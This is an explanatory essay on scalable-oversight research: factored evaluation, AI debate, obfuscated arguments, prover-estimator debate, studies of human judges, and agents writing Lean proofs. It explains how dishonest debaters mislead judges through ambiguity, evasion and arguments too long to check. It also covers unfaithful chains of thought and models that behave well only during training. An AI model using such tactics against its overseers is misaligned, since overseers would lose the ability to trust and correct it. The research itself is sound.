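Ought had no group of judges who read a complete depth-2 tree at once. Such a group would have shown how many errors came from seeing only one step rather than from not having the review, which neither of the other conditions can measure. These judges might not have noticed the activists' real age any more often, since they would have seen the same misleading quotations.

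The claims also required little inference. The trees were so small that experts had to choose claims close to the wording of the review, and Ought warned that the results might be weak evidence about claims that need more reasoning. Ought's own employees chose the claims and knew the purpose of the experiment, and they may have been better at arguing for true claims than for false ones. If so, the judges succeeded partly because the arguments for false claims were weak, and more skilful experts would have fooled them more often.

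Ought disclosed all this and called the film-review analysis exploratory. In October 2019 it had announced a review board of ten academics, recruited that year to make its experiments more rigorous. For a second round, it wanted to fix the settings in advance, choose claims independently of the trees, give judges the same amount of text at every depth, and compare levels further apart than one and two. It hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually settle more kinds of claim than trees of depth 2, and that judges could check claims about whole collections of books. But Ought had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before it published these plans.

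## Debates judged by people, and arguments too long for anyone to check

While Ought was running its judging games, a team at OpenAI was testing debate, a related scheme that needs only one judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for training AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave more true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

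"AI safety via debate" uses an example that Ought also used as a test problem, the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers Bob's answer until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, without anyone listing every beach and temperature. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali beat her first answer.

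All the possible points and counterpoints form a large tree. In factored evaluation, different judges look at different parts of that tree. In debate, one judge normally reads the whole exchange, which follows only one path through the tree. The debaters choose the path, as they did in Ought's Most Interesting Branch, so the judge doesn't have to think of good subquestions. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to amplification. Both aim for an overseer who knows everything the model has learned.

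A debate can settle a very large question by following a single chain of smaller ones. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits that half and gives counts in the same way, and after 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge checks whether that number is prime and doesn't have to count the primes.

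This works only if Bob knows in every round which half contains the error. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, for whom this is easy, and proved that such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered this only as an analogy for debates with human judges. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

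### Physics puzzles and slippery answers

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and two colleagues tried debate with people in every role. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of physics but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The debaters understood the puzzles well. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other a clearly worse one.

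In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (February 2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target of more than 90 per cent correct verdicts, with each judge taking at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. They wanted honesty to have an advantage that no dishonest strategy could remove, not just a small statistical gain over some baseline. Free-form debates fell far short of the target, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

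Much of the trouble came from evasion. A dishonest debater who disliked a question could pretend not to understand it and then ask one of his own. He could also break up the puzzle in a misleading way and say only true things about the parts. The honest debater then spent her time attacking his framework instead of building her own case.

The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters supported their answers with two to four short claims and wrote objections to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. The judge could consult earlier rounds to see what the words meant but ruled on one narrow claim, much like a judge in Ought's film-review experiment. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater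 choose which objection to pursue.

Short claims were often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this. One argued that when the air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub needn't overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If it means the ice and air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but they don't displace more. The debater can use the first meaning when his opponent attacks the first half of the argument, and the second when she attacks the second half. She has 250 characters to explain the trick to a judge who finds displacement confusing.

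The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions copies of her opponent as he was when he made the statement. The copies don't know which half of the argument she plans to attack, so they can't choose the meaning that suits him. If they all give the same meaning, she attacks whichever half of the argument is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, she shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can copy an AI system but not a person, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for the copies. In one, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answers in the debater's place.

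In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described more repairs in *Debate update*. One dealt with arguments whose claims are all true but don't support the conclusion, the fault Ought's judges had missed in the argument about the Chinese film. Debaters could now spend the next round on whether the claims together supported the answer. Another repair changed the scoring. If a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true and a dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent, a judge who simply picks the better forecast will choose the dishonest one 98 per cent of the time. The new rule penalised the dishonest debater so heavily when the claim was false that the honest number did better on average.

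Inattentive judges were a problem too, so the team screened them. It accepted people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, which selected for judges who could follow an argument but didn't know the subject. The two write-ups describe tactics and fixes but don't report how often judges were right overall, so they don't show how close the later rules came to 90 per cent.

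### One false step in 1,024

Barnes ran into the most serious problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't point to a flaw in it.

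Barnes and Christiano later concluded that a dishonest debater can deliberately argue for a false conclusion through many plausible steps. The honest debater knows that one of the steps is wrong but not which one, so she cannot direct the judge to it. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

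They showed how it works with a small example in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and the dishonest debater wants to defend it. He picks a statement A that is about 50 per cent likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. In logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Exactly one of his two claims is therefore false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. He then uses two more uncertain statements, B and C, to split each claim again:

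1. If B, then A.
2. If step 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If step 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Steps 1 and 2 together imply A, and steps 3 and 4 together imply "if A, then F", so the four steps imply the conclusion, F. Exactly one of the steps is false.

| What is actually true | The false step |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1 |
| A is false, B is false | 2 |
| A is true, C is true | 3 |
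| A is true, C is false | 4 |

If A, B and C are independent, each step has a one in four chance of being the false one. The dishonest debater can keep splitting steps, and after ten rounds he has 1,024, only one of them false. The honest debater is certain that the argument fails, but must admit that any given step is 99.9 per cent likely to be sound. If she sends the judge to a random step, the judge will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it, and the dishonest debater wins.

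Suppose a judge sees an argument with 1,024 steps, and the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. Either one step is false, or every step is sound and the opponent is dishonest. The judge thinks at first that these are equally likely. If she checks 100 random steps and finds them all sound, the chance that the argument is false falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding the false step, if there is one, she would have to check 922 steps, so the debate would save her very little work.

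Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are long too. In Barnes and Christiano's published examples, honest arguments about physics had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument tree written out. To side with the honest debater on a single statement, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

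Sometimes the honest debater could persuade the judge to distrust the dishonest debater's whole approach. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number has no factor below some point and none above it, even though a quick test can show that the number has factors without finding any of them. Barnes and Christiano thought that judges could probably learn to distrust such arguments. Persuading the judge is harder in physics, where an expert may distrust an approach because she has solved many problems and senses that it will get messy, which she can't prove to someone who has solved none.

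Arguments too long for anyone to check are a problem for any method that relies on an expert to find the flaw. The rebutting experts in Ought's film-review experiment often knew what was wrong, so looser rules about explanations could have helped them, but no such rule helps an expert who doesn't know where the mistake is. Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer reliably, and the resulting tree can look just as good as a sound one until somebody checks all of it.

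Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument. An expert can often be justifiably 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

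The evidence from physics is limited, however, because a small group wrote the arguments. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. A better physicist might have found some of them quickly. The logical construction doesn't depend on skill at physics, but it requires a supply of relevant statements whose truth neither side knows.

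### Answering with probabilities

An early response was to avoid long searches. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, but the debater has to write out the full argument in steps that a person can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

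*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the doubter's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the subclaims are to be true, instead of looking for the false one. Alice then has to find a mistake in his probabilities by picking a subclaim and saying whether his number for it is too high or too low.

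Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one, says that his number is too low, and a person checks the subclaim. Nine times out of ten it is true, and Alice gains 0.1, the difference between 1 and 0.9. The tenth time it is false, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

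She does no better by saying that the number is too high. Bob can also say that the conclusion is certainly false, because he gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims as well as for each one alone. He can consistently hold that each subclaim is probably true but that they are not all true. The honest debater in the physics experiments held the same view, but the rules gave her no credit for saying so.

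In a longer debate, Alice splits the subclaim she has picked, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. Those probabilities imply a probability for the subclaim itself. If the implied probability differs from the one Bob gave earlier, Alice earns a reward for having predicted the direction of the change. A person judges only the last claim, which is not split further.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims, and has an argument that is not too sensitive to small errors, she can secure a positive average score in this game whatever Bob does. They also proved that if she often gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score below what an honest Alice would get, even when her argument is obfuscated. Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice, but he doesn't have to solve a problem that neither of them can solve.

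The second result shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the proof constructs it using the correct answers, so nobody could carry out the construction in practice. Developers would have to hope that training discovers something similar. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, this factor is more than a billion, so the guarantee is useful only when each split is small.

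### When one wrong study changes the answer

The condition on Alice's argument is called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. When ρ is low, a small chance of error in each subclaim leads to only a small chance of error in the conclusion.

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it. If two thirds of the studies support it, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If 50 out of 99 studies support it, a single mistake among those 50 would overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 50.

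The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With 99 studies at each split and three levels, a full search covers 970,299 claims, but with ρ = 4 about 64 debates may be enough. The argument with 1,024 steps gets no such reduction, because it splits each claim into two parts that must both be true. This makes ρ equal to 2, and over ten levels 2^10 is again 1,024. Ought's weakest-link rule has the same drawback.

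Even if Alice is honest, she will lose if her only argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this because the protocol can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. They also thought people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Mathematical proofs are an obvious exception, since one bad step can ruin a proof, and the researchers suggested having a computer check them.

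The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error caused by how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Two of them then led work on a successor. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives Bob a simpler choice. He can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once, or he can pick a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure.

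In the drug example, if Alice's conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support must be bad, so a random pick exposes her at least one time in four. Over three levels, the chance of catching her is at least one in 64, and about 150 debates would catch her with 90 per cent probability. This guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average over many questions. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

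Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions. This strengthens the case for Barnes and Christiano's conclusion. Random checks work when a false conclusion requires many false steps, but they barely reduce the work of checking an argument that a single hidden error can overturn.

The proofs assume that the person who judges the last step of a debate is always right. But Ought's judges often disagreed about a single step with a few lines of evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, therefore requires both reliable human judgements and a protocol that withstands obfuscation.

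### Judges who can't read the text

Several groups have measured how well people judge debates. The early debates were about hidden texts, as in Ought's 2019 game, but one judge followed each debate in full. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard reading questions. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time. Their debaters included members of New York University's debate team and could show the judge quotations that were certified as genuine, as Michael explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

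The experiment compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges of consultancy were right 74 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges reached 88 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for people who answered without help. Judges in both debate experiments fell just short of the 90 per cent accuracy that Barnes and Christiano wanted, on questions that a well-chosen quotation can often settle.

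More recent studies have moved away from hidden texts, and their judges have done much worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Among judges with sceptical views, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent after a debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent after a consultancy. The debate group started with higher accuracy, so it gained only two percentage points more than the consultancy group, and the difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant.

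Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 human judges in all. The judges chose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy did not improve it. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but final accuracy was not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

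Style can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of them, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, padding or faulty logic. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary attempt might have less effect.

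Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. Some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the stories were.

Overall, these judges did little better than chance, even though the debaters were told not to invent facts. Both sides used the same evidence but disagreed about what it meant, so quoting it could not settle the dispute. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Liu and colleagues did not test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would make them more accurate.

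## Language models do the pieces and people check them, 2021 to 2026

Ought planned a second round of film-review experiments but never published one. Owain_Evans (2020) announced the first round on the forum LessWrong, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later asked, in the post's only comment, whether it was Ought's final report on the subject. He found the experiments inconclusive, had seen no sign of the promised follow-up, and wondered what this implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Ought's list of announcements, *Updates*, includes no later experiment with human participants. The entries after the film reviews cover a $3.8 million donation round, a forecasting project and Elicit, an AI research assistant.

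Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from August 2022, comes closest to a reply. Someone asked why Ought was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Ought answered that its early experiments had been "pure alignment research", and it doubted that their results would hold up once people used the method in earnest. It said that users' questions make it easier to choose tasks worth studying, and that its staff liked building things. Ought did not say that the film-review experiments had counted against factored cognition. The end of the experiments is therefore weak evidence that the idea fails, though clear successes would have given Ought a reason to continue.

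Elicit grew out of Ought's work on forecasting. Ought had written software to combine people's forecasts with those of models, and decided that forecasters mostly lacked good research and reasoning. In December 2020 it invited people to test a research assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. By August 2022 more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, which finds academic papers and answers questions about them, and about 10,000 used it each month. Ought later made Elicit an independent public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a commercial one, and the new company raised $9 million.

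### A novel in 200 pieces

OpenAI had meanwhile tried task splitting on much longer texts than film reviews. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. Christiano was one of the team's two managers. The model could take in 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, but the books in its training set averaged more than 100,000 words.

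A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which produced about 20 longer summaries, and combined those in groups of up to eight until one remained. A typical book needed four levels of summary. Because the program split the book, nobody needed the skill of dividing up a task, which Ought's participants had found so hard to learn. The model was also given as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit in its input, so the pieces were less isolated than Ought's workspaces.

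People supervised the model at every level, either by writing a summary or by choosing the better of two. At the lowest level they read a passage of the book, and at higher levels they read only the summaries from the level below. Wu and colleagues told the higher-level graders to judge a summary against those summaries, not against the book, so graders might not penalize a summary for repeating earlier errors. But nobody had to read a whole novel to give feedback. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same kind of data from people who read the whole book would cost more than 50 times as much per example.

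The researchers tested the finished model on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15 per cent got a 5. Readers sometimes gave human summaries these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and the model's often read like lists of events.

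The readers also gave whole-book summaries much lower scores than graders gave to the separate pieces at any level. Wu and colleagues expected this, since mistakes from every level end up in the final summary. The two sets of scores measure different things, because a grader who sees a dozen summaries isn't asked about the book. A judge in factored evaluation is in the same position, and here people who knew the whole text could show how much the graders had missed by seeing only part of it.

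Some of the mistakes came directly from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model's interpretation was reasonable given only that passage, and a grader who saw nothing else might well have approved it. Taking "kids" in a film review to mean teenagers is the same kind of error.

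Omissions are harder to catch. A detail near the start of a mystery may matter only because of something 300 pages later, after the model has already kept or dropped it. Wu and colleagues also worried about a growing love or resentment that shows only in small touches, each too minor for a chapter summary. Such a theme reaches the final summary only if it is kept through four rounds of cutting, even though dropping it is the sensible choice in each round. Summaries can also give too much space to minor details. One model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* gives two of its eight sentences to a woman called Laura who has breast cancer.

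The tree lets a person trace a suspicious fact in a summary down through the levels to the passage it came from. In a few minutes, she can find out, for example, that a marriage proposal in the summary was an invitation to dance in the original text. She can't trace a fact that the model left out, because no sentence in the final summary leads to it.

Supervising the upper levels more heavily didn't solve the problem. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages and their joint summary did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. Later language models can read an entire novel at once, so OpenAI would no longer have to split the books for the model, but grading is still limited by how fast people read.

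### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought built Elicit on the principle that people should supervise a system's reasoning steps and not just its results. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A government that relies on a forecast about the distant future can't wait to see whether it comes true. The forecast is only as good as its assumptions and evidence, and a model trained to produce forecasts that look good may get worse in the respects that nobody can measure. In the extreme case, a model might behave well only until training ends.

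In the question-and-answer session, Ought showed how Elicit might split the question "Was this a double-blind study?" into whether the participants knew which treatment they received and whether the researchers knew. The part about participants leads to the question of whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mention one, and finally whether a particular paragraph says there was one. A model answers this last question and gives its level of confidence and the phrases that support the answer. A person can check such an answer in seconds, as Judge C could in the game about Project Habakkuk.

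Ought wanted to build large systems from small models without training them together on the final result. One questioner objected that the small models might be misaligned. Ought replied that a small model is less able to hide a scheme, and that a narrow task makes it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. Ought did not expect to avoid training on final results altogether, but thought that doing less of it would still help.

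Language models in 2022 were too weak to do complicated tasks in one go, so developers had to split the work whether or not they cared about alignment. Reppert and colleagues expected the advantage of splitting tasks to be temporary. They wrote that without better tools, training on outcomes would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

### Finding the step that failed

Reppert and colleagues built ICE, a program that records every call to a language model and displays the calls as a tree. A developer starts with a crude way of splitting a task and runs it on examples with known answers. When an answer is wrong, she looks through the tree for the step that failed, improves that step (often by splitting it further), and runs everything again.

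One of their tasks was to read a report of a medical trial and say whether the trial used a placebo, and if so what it was. Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. It got the first question right for 71 per cent of 48 trials and the second right for 25 per cent of 20 trials. In all 14 mistakes on the first question, the trial had used a placebo but the method had picked a paragraph that didn't clearly say so.

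The developers added two ways of answering the first question. One was to follow the steps they took when reading a trial themselves, which were to list the groups of patients, describe each group, ask whether any of them received a placebo, and ask whether patients could tell which group they were in. The other was to ask about each paragraph separately and combine the answers. Together these raised the score on that question to 98 per cent. For the second question, they had the model rank the paragraphs by relevance and answer from several of the most relevant instead of just one, which raised the score to 65 per cent.

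Nearly all of the improvement on the first question came from checking every paragraph. The method based on people's reasoning contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo group, its next step concluded that patients might have recognised the placebo, which changed the final answer to "unclear". A short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 per cent on the same question, but only 10 per cent on describing the placebo. Splitting the task therefore helped mainly by making the model read the whole paper. The gain on the harder question was proportionally larger, but it amounted to eight more correct descriptions out of 20.

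A second task included finding how many patients in each group had kept to their treatment. Accuracy rose from 53 to 70 per cent. The papers did not report this for 79 of the 135 groups, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59 per cent, better than Ought's initial method. To see where that method went wrong, the developers gave it the correct paragraphs and left the answering step unchanged, which raised its accuracy to 77 per cent. This test used an oracle, as Mosaic did, but to help locate a failure rather than to skip the easy parts.

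Adding steps did not reliably improve the answers. An improved way of choosing paragraphs brought accuracy to 61 per cent. The developers then tested five versions using four further additions, alone or in combination. Four versions scored between 54 and 58 per cent, and the fifth scored 70. On the third task, questions about papers on language processing, accuracy rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

Reppert and colleagues noted that they always had the correct answer when they looked for a faulty step. A developer who knows there was a placebo can work backwards to the step that missed it. Ought's judges in 2020 had no correct answer to work back from. The method therefore shows that people can repair a split task when they know it has gone wrong, whereas factored evaluation requires them to notice that it has gone wrong.

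Decomposition can also fail when every piece is right. Reppert and colleagues cite an experiment by Press and colleagues (2022) on questions for which a language model could answer every subquestion correctly. The model still got about 40 per cent of the full questions wrong, and a person who checked only its answers to the subquestions would have found no errors.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

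All of this assumes that a model's written steps are the ones that produce its answer. A language model asked to explain its reasoning writes a step-by-step explanation, called a chain of thought, which may only partly reflect how it reached its answer. In earlier experiments, some models kept the same answer after researchers cut the explanation short or inserted mistakes into it. Others followed a hint in the question without mentioning it.

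Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether splitting a question into smaller ones makes a model's explanation reflect more accurately how it reached its answer. The researchers, at Anthropic, used a model related to the company's Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members.

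They compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into subquestions. In the first, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single run, so it could see the original question throughout. In the second, called factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question, much like a worker in Mosaic. The model then received the answers and could ask more subquestions or give a final answer.

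| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading hint | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

High numbers in the two middle rows mean that the answer depends on the written reasoning. For inserted mistakes, most of the improvement came from writing subquestions, and answering them in separate contexts added a little. But when the input contained a hint, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, subquestions in one context gave even less protection than a chain of thought. Separate contexts reduced the damage to 3.6 points, because a model counting the members of Guster isn't given the user's suggestion.

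Answering subquestions in isolation also gave lower accuracy than chain of thought. Worked examples alone, without any written reasoning, gave 79.7 per cent accuracy. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to that, while factored decomposition added only 2.1. Some of the shortfall probably came from subquestions that made no sense on their own. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw this problem repeatedly while preparing their examples and tried to fix it by adding better ones.

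When an answer follows from the written steps, mistakes in those steps carry over into the answer, as in the multiplication where Worker C swapped two digits. Faithful reasoning makes the steps worth checking, but someone still has to find the errors, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not ask people to look for them.

Reppert and colleagues describe studies by Xie and colleagues (2022) in which users could ask a question-answering model subquestions before deciding whether to believe it. This helped them tell when the model was right. Users chose what to probe and saw the whole question, so they were closer to the first judge in Ought's 2019 game than to a judge who rates a single step.

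People can also benefit from a model's help without a set method for splitting questions into parts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022), participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions and, under a time limit, questions about long texts. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Nobody divided the questions for them, so a study of decomposition needs to compare it with plain conversation to show that any improvement comes from the splitting.

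Stuhlmüller also wanted Elicit to split up the checking. He suggested that models list the ways a claim could be wrong and test each one, so that the person checking wouldn't have to think of the right fault themselves. Such a list could have helped the judges of the claim about the Chinese film.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

By 2026 language models were completing divided tasks thousands of times larger than any of these. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in a 129-page argument. Dozens of Claude agents, copies of a model that can use tools and work for long periods, rewrote that argument in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. They took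 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In the first attempts, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively, a failure Relay players would have recognised. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), Peng's group, describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, which people and agents can work on in parallel.

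Any agent on Prove2Me could split a statement into smaller ones, and any other agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. The platform kept each statement in a separate file from its proof, so an agent could use a theorem without reading the proof, just as a worker in Mosaic could pass on a pointer without opening it. It also stored a description of each statement in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse results.

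Two months later Anthropic repeated the proof without Prove2Me. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 agents a shared database, a shared code repository and a list of 60 statements to prove. One agent led, and the other 999 took work from it. The team finished in 28.7 hours, and the model generated a third as much text as it had with Prove2Me.

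| | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Finite simple groups, October | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million |

The November result suggests that a stronger model needs less help organising the work. But the agents started with 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, a sentence on the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the September proof, so they did not have to find the main divisions themselves. Having one leader may also have helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined input and output, and have trouble when they must deal with one another as peers. Passing a question down a tree and an answer back up is the tool-like kind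 of cooperation.

The October project was about the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents to translate the proof into Lean. They gave the agents an initial plan, and the work came to 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report. The tasks averaged more than 100,000 lines of code each, so they were much larger than tasks that take 15 minutes of thought.

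None of these teams worked under the restrictions of factored cognition. Their agents could read one another's code and notes, and could work on a problem far longer than a participant in Mosaic could. All three projects also started from proofs that people already had. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a human project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the September result. He regards it as a demonstration of what formalisation can now do. The result is strong evidence that agents can carry out an enormous divided task when the overall plan exists, but much weaker evidence about the harder problem Stuhlmüller described, in which the workers must also find the plan.

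### A program in the judge's place

Lean's kernel, the small program at the centre of the system, checked that each step in the 29,500 intermediate theorems follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. No human judge read these theorems. Ought's judges gave the same step very different probabilities, but the kernel's result is the same every time, so nobody has to choose a percentile or a threshold.

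Checking steps in Lean removes a drawback of large trees. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, every extra step gave a judge another chance to reject a sound argument. Lean's rule is even stricter, since one bad step invalidates the proof, but a correctly written step always passes. If an agent leaves a gap, Lean rejects the step, and the agent can repair it and try again at once. The players who spent seven hours on step numbers had no comparable way to find out which line was wrong.

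A false argument with 1,024 steps, one of them faulty, would also fail. The honest expert doesn't have to find the faulty step, because a program can check all of them.

People still have to check that the agents proved the right statement. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the agents' statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. People therefore need to judge only one statement and place some trust in the checker, instead of judging thousands of steps. Ought's film reviews can't be checked this way, because nobody can write down exact rules for whether a quotation shows that a critic was glad.

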